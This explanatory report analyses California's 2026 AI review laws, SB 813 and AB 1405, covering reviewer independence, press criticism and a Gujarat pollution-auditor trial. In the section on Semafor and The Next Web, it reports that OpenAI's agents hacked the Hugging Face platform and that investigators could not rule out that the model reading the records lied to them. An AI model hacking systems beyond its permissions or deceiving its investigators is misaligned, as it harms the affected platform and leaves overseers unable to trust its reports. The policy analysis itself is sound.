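# Do California's 2026 AI verification laws favor large developers and keep reviews secret?

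## What do SB 813 and AB 1405 set up?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California laws about outside reviews of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, on September 9, 2026. Both give duties to the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. Under SB 813 (Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes), the agency writes criteria for recognizing organizations that are expert in judging the risks of AI. Under AB 1405 (Chapter 178), it keeps a public registry of AI auditors, and registered auditors must follow rules of conduct.

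Both laws regulate reviewers but don't require developers to hire one. Critics have still objected that developers will pick and pay their own reviewers, that the findings can stay confidential, and that such a system suits companies that are already large. Much of that dispute depends on the wording of the statutes, which is brief. The chaptered version of SB 813, the final text on file with the Secretary of State, is 1,669 words long in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site.

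### Outside review and SB 53

In an outside review, someone other than the developer examines an AI system or its safeguards. The reviewer can test the model, read the company's internal records, or do both. Companies could already commission such reviews before the 2026 laws, as CIO Dive noted, but few rules governed the reviewers. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group that supported AB 1405, wrote in a letter that AI auditors in the United States had almost no professional or ethical standards to follow, unlike financial auditors. The letter appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page with the bill's text, votes and official analyses.

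California's main law on the most powerful models is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they handle safety. The law applies to developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train, and those with gross annual revenue above $500 million must disclose more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025). Developers also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

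SB 53 does not require an outsider to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Several bills had proposed independent audits of AI systems, but Assembly staff wrote in August 2026 that California had not yet enacted any such requirement.

### Auditors, covered audits and IVOs

Both laws define a *covered AI audit* identically, as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. The audit can be voluntary. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required, but the final definition has no such limit. A developer that voluntarily hires a firm to check its compliance with SB 53 is therefore probably buying a covered AI audit.

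SB 813 and AB 1405 define an *AI auditor* slightly differently. SB 813 defines one as anyone who carries out a covered audit for someone else, and it lists individuals, partnerships, corporations, academic institutions and nonprofits as possible auditors. AB 1405 covers more work, because it counts any assessment of an AI system for another party, but its list omits academic institutions and nonprofits. The omission may matter little, because many nonprofits and universities are corporations.

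Only SB 813 provides for *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

A hypothetical example shows how a compliance audit differs from a risk assessment. Suppose a large developer promises in its SB 53 framework to test every new model before release for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and to have a named executive approve the results. An auditor would ask for the test logs and the signed approval, and would report whether the company had kept its promise. A risk assessor would test the model directly, perhaps with biologists, and report how much useful help it gave. The company could pass the audit and still have a dangerous model if the tests it promised were too weak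 to catch the problem.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in a letter supporting SB 813. It wrote that AI audits look at internal controls, whereas IVOs can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves." The letter is among the official analyses in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The statute blurs this division. By definition an IVO is a kind of AI auditor, and SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which check compliance. Yet under section 8898.4 an IVO need not audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency." Most likely, legislators wanted to admit organizations that only test models, since the exemption would otherwise have little purpose. The agency will have to settle this when it writes the criteria.

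### Designation and registration

The agency uses its judgment to decide which applicants to designate as IVOs. Applicants submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify them. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider at least whether an organization can assess risk, whether it has people with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider grounds including false statements in an application or audit report, poor record-keeping, and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and changes in its funding.

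AB 1405 requires auditors to assign people with the necessary skills, but the agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before adding it to the public registry. To register, an auditor supplies its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the professional standards it applies. The agency publishes all this and issues a number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. The registry will also carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

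Oversight of auditors happens mostly after the fact. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General or, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem, remove the auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants must also register, but they can meet AB 1405's rules on independence and report content by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints about them.

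Registered auditors pay an annual fee, which the agency cannot set above the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency put that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year.

### The timetable

Several years separate the signing of the laws from their full operation.

| Date | Law | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 813 | The law takes effect |
| By January 1, 2028 | SB 813 | The agency publishes application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and has procedures for suspending or ending a designation |
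| No date | SB 813 | The agency designates its first IVO |
| At least 12 months after designation | SB 813 | An IVO submits its first annual report |
| By January 1, 2029 | AB 1405 | The agency opens the registry, sets fees and starts taking misconduct reports |
| From January 1, 2029 | AB 1405 | Unregistered persons may not offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits |

SB 813 sets a deadline for the criteria but none for the first designation, and it does not require the agency to designate anyone. An earlier version would have required a state commission to designate "one or more" IVOs. If the agency publishes its criteria on the last permitted day and designates an organization immediately, the first annual report will reach the Legislature in January 2029 at the earliest. A slow application process would delay it.

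Under AB 1405, the agency may open the registry as late as January 1, 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. Unless the agency opens it earlier, auditors will have no time to register before the ban starts. Until the ban starts, anyone may sell a compliance audit in California without registering. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025 with a start date of January 1, 2027, and the Senate's amendments delayed it by two years.

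The agency could also designate an IVO before the registry exists, in 2028 or sooner if it finishes the criteria early. AB 1405's rules of conduct for registered auditors would not yet bind that organization, so only SB 813's independence criteria would apply to it.

### What developers have to do

SB 813 added a chapter to the Government Code that does not require anyone to hire an IVO or submit to an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California (Section 8898.4). A company is also not liable solely because it failed to meet a standard under the chapter. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

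AB 1405 sets requirements for auditors but does not require developers to have their systems audited. Auditors may not sell or carry out covered AI audits without registering. Once registered, they may not, for example, audit their own work or retaliate against employees who report misconduct. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements", which gives the impression that developers must have audits.

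From 2029, a developer in California can go without outside review under these two laws. It can commission a pure risk assessment from anyone, including a group that is neither registered nor designated, because the ban covers only audits of compliance with state law. It must use a registered auditor for a compliance audit. Designation as an IVO gives an organization no exclusive right to any kind of work, so its value will depend on how much weight customers, insurers and courts give it.

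That could change without any amendment to SB 813 or AB 1405. A later law might require audits of some class of AI systems, and the auditors allowed to perform them would then come from the registry. Senate staff described AB 1405 as a way to identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future."

### Authors, sponsors and votes

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 813. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also a Democrat, wrote AB 1405. In California, a bill may also have a sponsor, usually an outside group that proposes it to a legislator and campaigns for it. AB 1405 had no sponsor other than its author.

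Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, sponsored SB 813, although the official documents are inconsistent about this. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from January, lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Assembly staff still called Fathom the sponsor in late August. The final Senate analysis instead lists the source as "Author" and Fathom among the supporters. None of these documents explains the change. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* also named Fathom as sponsor when the bill passed.

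The Legislature held its final votes on both bills on August 30, 2026. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 to 0. The Senate passed AB 1405 by 29 to 10, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 60 to 6. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 to 7 in January 2026, and the Assembly had passed an earlier version of AB 1405 by 62 to 4 in June 2025.

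SB 813 changed considerably before it became law, and many descriptions of it are out of date. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covers an earlier version, which would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety. McNerney removed the commission by amendment on August 24, 2026, sixteen days before the governor signed the bill, and the job of setting criteria for IVOs went to the Government Operations Agency. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still mentions the commission, but the enacted text below it does not.

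## What did critics say in September 2026?

Only a handful of articles criticized SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, and most ran to a few hundred words. Semafor and The Next Web published theirs shortly before Newsom signed the bills, but the Legislature had already passed the final text, so both articles were about the laws as they now stand. Gizmodo and a smaller site, Forkast, published theirs around the time of the signing. The writers raised different objections, and all four articles got something about the laws wrong.

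### Semafor and The Next Web on cost and payment

On September 4, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), wrote in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws like SB 813 "become outdated almost immediately" and that AI oversight might be impossible or too expensive. Albergotti argued that frontier models have grown so large that people need other AI models to analyze them, and cited an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for, and OpenAI covered the cost. Albergotti wanted rules from people willing to be wrong and change course.

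The complaint about outdated laws applies only partly to SB 813, because the statute contains no technical test that could become outdated. The agency sets the criteria for reviewers, and it must review those criteria regularly and revise them as technology changes. Delay is a more serious problem, since the first criteria may not appear until 2028 and the law sets no interval for revising them afterwards.

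The $400,000 figure is also a poor guide to what a review under these laws would cost. METR was reconstructing a single incident from more than 70,000 messages between agents, whereas a compliance auditor would mostly read internal records and interview staff.

A day later, *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), from The Next Web (TNW), raised a concern about independence in the same investigation. OpenAI had supplied the credits for free, and METR had used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. TNW concluded that in the only large example available, "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company." It added that the European Union had appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June, but that this did not settle who pays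 for the computing power either.

The Next Web's argument was about payment and dependence. It did not argue that the laws favor developers that already hold a large share of the market, or that they keep findings confidential. It does not appear to have published a later article on these laws that argues either point.

TNW's evidence is one investigation, which METR carried out after an incident and outside any state scheme. OpenAI contributed computing credits, which, unlike a fee, the reviewer can't keep as income. But the example does show that a reviewer with no other way to pay for the analysis depends on the developer's help to do it, and a rule about fees could miss that kind of dependence.

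### Gizmodo and Forkast on the industry's support

Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* covered the signing with some sarcasm. According to its subheading, the bills had received two thumbs up, "one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic." Gizmodo advised readers to keep in mind that the AI industry liked the new laws but did not say what the companies stood to gain.

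The companies' support is weak evidence by itself. A developer might back a law because it expects an advantage over competitors, or because the law requires nothing of it. However, BSA (the Business Software Alliance), a trade association of software companies, opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported its objection that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

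Forkast came closest to saying that the laws protect incumbents. Its September 10 article, *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026), described OpenAI's support for California's bills as part of a plan to build a "regulatory moat", a set of rules that keeps competitors out. The source is weak because the site bills the author as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI persona, and most of the argument concerns the federal rules that OpenAI wants.

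According to Nair, OpenAI wants federal rules to cover only the top laboratories and to exempt startups and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nair concluded that this would raise the barrier for smaller competitors. That reasoning also has a gap, because the exemption would spare those competitors the cost of complying. The rules could still raise the barrier for a startup about to outgrow the exemption, or for smaller developers if customers began to expect them to meet the standards written for the largest ones, but Nair made neither argument.

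An interviewee had made the moat argument more clearly two weeks earlier, telling Fortune (2026) on August 25 that strengthening SB 53 would push costs onto "independent model developers, smaller upstarts". The costs would include staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and committees to review them, all of which slow development. A year before, OpenAI had warned Newsom that smaller companies should not carry burdens meant for larger ones. Neither statement was about SB 813 or AB 1405.

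### Errors in the press reports

Some reports made the laws sound much stronger than they are. CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and Nair wrote that SB 813 "mandates independent AI risk assessments". Neither law requires independent audits or assessments. Richard Ramos's story under the CBS headline was more careful and described "a framework for independent audits". Annemarije de Boer's Gadget Review piece, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, correctly adds in its full headline that the laws don't "Ban or Audit a Single Model Yet". The error matters most to the argument about small firms, because compulsory audits would cost every developer money.

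TNW wrote that the agency must certify IVOs by January 1, 2028. The law sets that deadline for the agency's criteria and procedures, but sets no deadline for designating any IVO. The official digest at the top of the statute may have caused the confusion, because it puts both the deadline and the definition of a designated IVO in one long sentence. TNW's claim also appears on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, where *California is deciding who may verify AI* reproduces the opening of the article.

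Albergotti wrote that IVOs could test frontier models "before they are released", and TNW repeated this, crediting Semafor. An IVO could do so if a developer invited it, but SB 813 does not set up any testing before release. According to the text on GovBuddy, when the agency writes its criteria, it must consider how well an organization can assess an AI system or model "in operation". Nothing in the law lets a reviewer block a model's release. If reviewers had that power, the objection about payment would be more urgent, because a lenient reviewer could clear a dangerous model for sale.

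Gizmodo reported that SB 813 creates a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write voluntary safety standards. The line under de Boer's headline also mentions a standards commission. But McNerney's August amendments had already removed the commission, and BSA welcomed the change in a letter the next day. The reports probably relied on older official documents, such as the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

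This last error affects the argument about industry influence. With the commission gone, the agency will write criteria for reviewers but not safety standards for AI systems, which leaves companies less to influence. Companies still have some opportunity for influence, because the agency must convene working groups and ask those groups to help identify standards.

### Four claims to test against the laws

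The objections amount to four claims. Some come from the articles above, while others rest mainly on the wording of the statutes.

#### Developers pay their reviewers

TNW made a version of this claim. It assumes that the money comes from the developer, and that the money affects the reviewer's judgment.

Both laws allow developers to pay their reviewers. Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Under AB 1405, reasonable compensation for an audit is not by itself a forbidden financial interest, according to the text on CalMatters. Neither law provides for the state or another outside party to choose and pay the reviewer, an arrangement that would make the claim false.

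The effect on an IVO's judgment is harder to determine. SB 813 bans any fee whose payment or amount depends on what the review finds, but an IVO might still go easy on a developer in the hope of more work.

The statute does not mention free computing credits like those OpenAI gave METR, but it requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide whether a reviewer that relies on donated credits meets that test.

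#### Findings stay private

None of the four September articles claimed that California's laws favor large developers and keep reviews secret. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on September 10 that there were complaints about secrecy, but they concerned the Trump administration, which had kept the details of a voluntary federal assessment program private.

The claim therefore depends on whether the statutes let a developer keep a bad report to itself, and both do. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company under audit. The report must cover the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, but neither the auditor nor the company has to publish it or send it to the agency. Neither the public registry nor the IVOs' annual reports have to include findings about any particular model.

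The claim that reviews will be kept secret could be true, because neither law requires anyone to publish them. But neither law forbids publication, so much will depend on the contract between the developer and its reviewer.

#### Costs weigh more on small firms

The interviewee in Fortune made this argument about SB 53, and Nair made it about federal rules. It applies to the 2026 laws only if small companies are required to buy reviews and those reviews cost them more, relative to their size, than they cost large companies.

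A review may well cost small companies more relative to their size, since some of the work is the same for any company. But small companies don't have to buy one, and would feel pressure to do so only if customers, insurers or investors began to ask for reviews, or if another law required them.

A new law is a real possibility. On November 18, Newsom announced further plans in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would make third-party oversight mandatory, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, had already told MLex that the September laws were a first step toward auditing requirements. If California adopts a mandate, whether it favors large developers will depend on which developers it covers. A mandate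 that applied only to the largest would not directly leave small firms worse off.

#### Large firms shape the standards and gain legal protection

Gizmodo hinted at industry influence, and Nair argued more directly that it existed. Neither discussed how much a review would help a developer in court. Influence over the standards and protection from lawsuits depend on separate parts of SB 813, so one could be real without the other.

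On standards, the law requires the working groups to include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" as well as AI safety experts. It does not set the number of each or reserve seats for small developers. The agency must also consult others "as appropriate" from a list that includes startups. The claim would be true if engineers from the largest companies dominated the groups and the agency adopted their proposals, but the agency could prevent that by balancing the membership or departing from the proposals.

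Under an early draft, if an approved private body had certified a model, a court hearing an injury claim would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The digests of successive versions on CalMatters show that legislators dropped this provision. Under the enacted law, an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer can offer the audit as evidence, but the court can still find against the developer. How much this protects developers will depend on how much weight judges and juries give an audit. Any advantage for large firms will depend on whether smaller ones can afford such audits.

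## Can a reviewer paid by the developer be independent under these laws?

Under both laws, a developer can choose and pay its reviewer and decide whether to rehire it. The laws try to protect the reviewer's judgment through rules about fees, jobs and conflicts of interest, and through the threat of losing a designation or a place on the registry. These rules would stop some obvious ways of buying a favorable report, but they do much less to stop a reviewer from going easy on a developer to keep it as a client. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this is a serious weakness.

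### Payment and control under SB 813

SB 813's rule against fees that depend on the findings stops a developer from promising a bonus for a clean assessment or withholding the last instalment after a bad one. In the text on GovBuddy, this rule appears in a list of matters the agency must consider when it writes the criteria for designation. But it is worded as a direct ban ("shall not accept"), so the agency probably can't leave it out.

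The limit to "market rates" should stop a developer from disguising a gift as a fee, but the law sets no minimum. If developers choose the cheapest reviewer, the market rate could fall below the cost of careful work, as it did among the Indian auditors.

The agency must also consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The statute suggests "contractual safeguards", which might include a clause that denies the developer the right to edit the findings. The statute's wording on dependence covers operations and management but not finances, so an IVO that earned 90% of its income from one developer would not break any express rule. The agency could still reject it under another criterion, which requires that financial relationships not affect an IVO's judgment. It could also limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client.

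Legislators added most of these protections late. The version of the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a July 1 hearing, covered only whether an IVO could identify and manage conflicts of interest, and that was still a proposed amendment. It did not ban contingent payment or include a criterion about the developer's control.

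The agency's procedures for ending a designation must also account for conflicts of interest that impair independence, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. SB 813 has no fines, public complaints page or protection for IVO employees who report wrongdoing.

### Conflicts of interest under AB 1405

AB 1405 has more detailed rules. According to the text on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. A large shareholding in the developer would almost certainly count, but a reasonable audit fee alone does not.

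AB 1405 does not expressly ban contingent fees. A fee that depended on a good result would probably still break the general rule, since it would give the auditor an obvious interest in the outcome. The agency could settle the question by adopting additional professional standards on independence, which the law allows.

An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the developer. It may sell the developer other services, as long as the relationship does not impair its independence. This rule against self-review could often be hard to apply to an auditor's recommendations. An audit report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency, so if the developer adopts them and the same auditor returns the next year, it will be checking its own suggestions. A one-line recommendation probably doesn't count as designing the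 control, but a detailed plan might.

The employment rules changed most between the 2025 draft and the enacted law. The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), barred an auditor from accepting employment with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The purpose was to "prevent possible collusion", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the auditee only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

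The new rule is stricter than the draft in one respect, since the draft would have let an auditor use the audit to negotiate a job that started a year later. But an auditor can hope to work at a leading AI company without discussing it, and so has a reason not to annoy that company. A year's wait would have made the job less attractive. Legislators may have feared that the wait would discourage scarce AI experts from auditing. The draft also had to override a part of California law that voids most contracts restricting where a person may work.

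The enacted law also makes it easier to move from a developer to an auditor. The draft barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The enacted law applies this bar only to individuals, and only if their old job gave them material responsibility for the subject of the audit or a material part in it. A developer's former safety engineer would usually have to wait a year before auditing its safety controls, while a former member of its sales team could start immediately. The engineer's new firm could still do the audit with other staff.

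Two other changes matter less. The draft barred an auditor from having any financial interest in the developer it audits, apart from the audit fee. The enacted rule allows interests too small to affect the auditor's judgment, but it also covers business and other relationships. The enacted law also omits the draft's ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, though a deliberate lie would still break the auditor's duty to exercise impartial judgment in reporting its findings.

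### The exemption for licensed accountants

The exemption from AB 1405's independence rules covers attestation or assurance work, in which an accountant gives a professional conclusion on a subject for others to rely on. Accountants doing this work must instead follow standards that include the California Accountancy Act and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and attestation standards. They must still keep audit records for ten years and obey the whistleblower rules.

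The rules for accounting firms aren't necessarily more lenient. The board that licenses a firm can discipline it for misconduct, and losing that license would hurt most firms far more than losing a place on the AI registry.

However, the rules that accountants are deemed to satisfy include any additional independence standards the agency adopts. If the agency limited how many years in a row an auditor could review the same developer, an accounting firm could plausibly argue that the limit did not bind it. The agency could plausibly answer that accountants qualify for the exemption only if they follow "all applicable professional standards", and that its limit is one of them.

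The procedure for complaints about accountants is also unclear. If the agency determines that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it notifies the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. But the agency's power to investigate has an exception for accountants, and the law doesn't explain how else the agency would determine that a violation had occurred. The agency can probably remove an accountant from the registry, because the removal provision covers any registered auditor.

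### Whistleblowers, complaints and removal

Enforcement of AB 1405 depends heavily on people reporting auditors, because the law provides for no routine inspections and auditors don't send their reports to the agency. A developer has little reason to complain about a lenient report, so the person most likely to report an auditor is a member of the audit team.

AB 1405 gives some protection to employees who report a registered auditor. The auditor may not stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or from using the agency's complaints page, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking AB 1405. The auditor also may not use an employment contract to prevent such reports, or retaliate against employees who make them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, industry groups including TechNet opposed these provisions. They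 argued that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protected whistleblowers, and that overlapping rules would confuse people about where to report.

AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees when they report the firm, but not when they report the developer. Suppose an audit finds that a developer skipped safety tests it had promised to run. If a manager at the audit firm deletes the finding to please the developer, AB 1405 protects an employee who reports the manager. If the firm reports the finding accurately and the developer ignores it, the firm has done what the law requires, and an employee who took the matter to the Attorney General would have to rely on another law for protection.

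The agency keeps misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, so it could notice a pattern of complaints. But AB 1405 sets no fines of its own and does not specify how long a removal from the registry lasts. Auditors also get a chance to fix a violation before they are removed, which makes sense for a missing document, but it's harder to see how an auditor would fix a biased report that a customer had already relied on.

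### Risk assessments may escape AB 1405's conduct rules

Nearly all of AB 1405's independence rules apply only to covered AI audits. An IVO's test of how dangerous a model is may not count as a covered audit, and if it doesn't, those rules would not apply to the kind of review that SB 813 was written to encourage.

The text mostly supports this reading. A covered audit looks at a company's controls, whereas a team that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon measures the model's abilities. The bill's history also supports it. In July 2026, SB 813's definition of a covered audit included an assessment under an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and such assessments were then the IVOs' main job. Legislators later dropped those words from the definition.

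The exemption for IVOs that don't audit compliance suggests that work as an IVO isn't always a covered audit, even though SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor.

The gap is narrower when a review mixes the two kinds of work. If a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to block questions about weapons with a filter, a test of that filter is probably a covered audit, because the developer needs the filter to comply with its framework and therefore with the law. A test of what the model can do with the filter switched off probably isn't. But a developer and an IVO could keep the second test outside AB 1405 by putting it in a separate contract.

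| Rule | IVO's risk assessment, under SB 813 alone | Registered auditor's covered audit, under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent payment | Banned | No express ban |
| Other conflicts of interest | Agency considers how the IVO manages them | Banned if reasonably expected to impair independence |
| Reviewing one's own work | No express rule | Banned |
| Taking a job with the developer | No express rule | Banned during the audit |
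| Using the developer's former staff | No express rule | 12-month wait if they worked on the subject of the audit |
| Protection for the reviewer's whistleblowers | None | Yes |
| Penalty | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry, referral to other authorities |

The agency can close most of this gap without new legislation. SB 813's criteria are minimums, so the agency could add AB 1405's rules on jobs and self-review to the conditions for designation, and could bar IVOs from punishing employees who report misconduct. These conditions would not cover a risk assessor that never applies for designation or registration.

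### Why a reviewer might still go easy on a client

Even a strict ban on contingent payment covers only the current contract. A reviewer can receive the same fee whatever it finds and still know that it will lose next year's work if its report is harsh. Neither law limits how many times a developer may hire the same reviewer.

Legislators allowed repeat audits on purpose. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have prevented an auditor from auditing the same company more than once, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Staff wrote that this "was not the intention of the bill", and its author agreed to amendments. In a repeat audit, a reviewer that already knows the company's systems can work faster and may spot changes that a newcomer would miss.

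A hypothetical example shows the temptation. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $6 million in profit from compliance audits over the next five years, including $1 million from one developer. The firm finds a problem that the developer would prefer not to see in writing. If it reports the problem in full, the developer will hire someone else. If it plays the problem down, it keeps the contract, unless the agency finds out and removes it from the registry, and then it loses the whole $6 million. In purely financial terms, leniency pays when

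*value of the future contracts > chance of detection × loss from removal.*

If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $300,000, well below the $1 million at stake, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. At 25%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which exceeds the gain from leniency. The break-even chance is one in six, or about 17%. "Detection" here has to include the agency's decision to remove the firm, so a complaint that ends with the auditor fixing the problem doesn't count.

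The break-even chance in this example is one-sixth, the same as the developer's share of the firm's profit. If the developer supplied half the profit, the agency would have to catch and remove lenient auditors half the time to remove the financial gain from leniency. Such dependence is a particular worry in frontier AI, which has so few large developers that a specialist reviewer may rely on two or three of them. Limiting the share of a reviewer's income that can come from one client would help, and so would better detection of lenient audits.

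The calculation leaves out several factors. Many reviewers care about getting the answer right, and a nonprofit with outside donors may not need the next contract. A reputation for rigor can also attract developers that need to convince skeptical customers. But other developers may hire a reviewer because it is lenient, which would make leniency worth more than the $1 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

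The best evidence on whether this temptation matters comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conducted with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollution in its air and water emissions, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator.

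The rules for this system included several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

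The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and put the other 233 under a new one, choosing at random. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
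- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives, and not simply from the trial attracting better auditors.

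The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator could choose the match.

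The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The pollution readings auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks.

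### How far the result applies to AI

California's arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one, since the developer picks and pays the reviewer. Gujarat's old rules were stricter in some respects, because auditors had to give up a client after three years and send their reports to the regulator, and AB 1405 requires neither. The trial is therefore good reason to doubt that qualifications, professional duties and a rarely used threat of removal will be enough to keep reviewers independent.

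The incentives differ, though. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, and a bad one could shut them down. A developer in California can skip the review, or commission one because it wants to know what's wrong. The pressure for a favorable report will be strongest when the developer plans to show it to customers, insurers or a court. That pressure would grow if California made outside reviews compulsory, as Newsom proposed in November.

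AI reviews are also harder to check. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare numbers. A second AI auditor could confirm that a developer ran a promised test and that an executive approved the results. But the adequacy of the developer's safeguards is partly a matter of judgment, so a disagreement between two reviewers would not prove that either was lenient. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be difficult without agreed standards.

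Random assignment would face different obstacles. Gujarat had 42 audit firms with similar skills in the first year of the trial, but far fewer organizations can test a frontier model for biological or cybersecurity risks. Developers would also resist giving a reviewer they didn't choose access to their secrets. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

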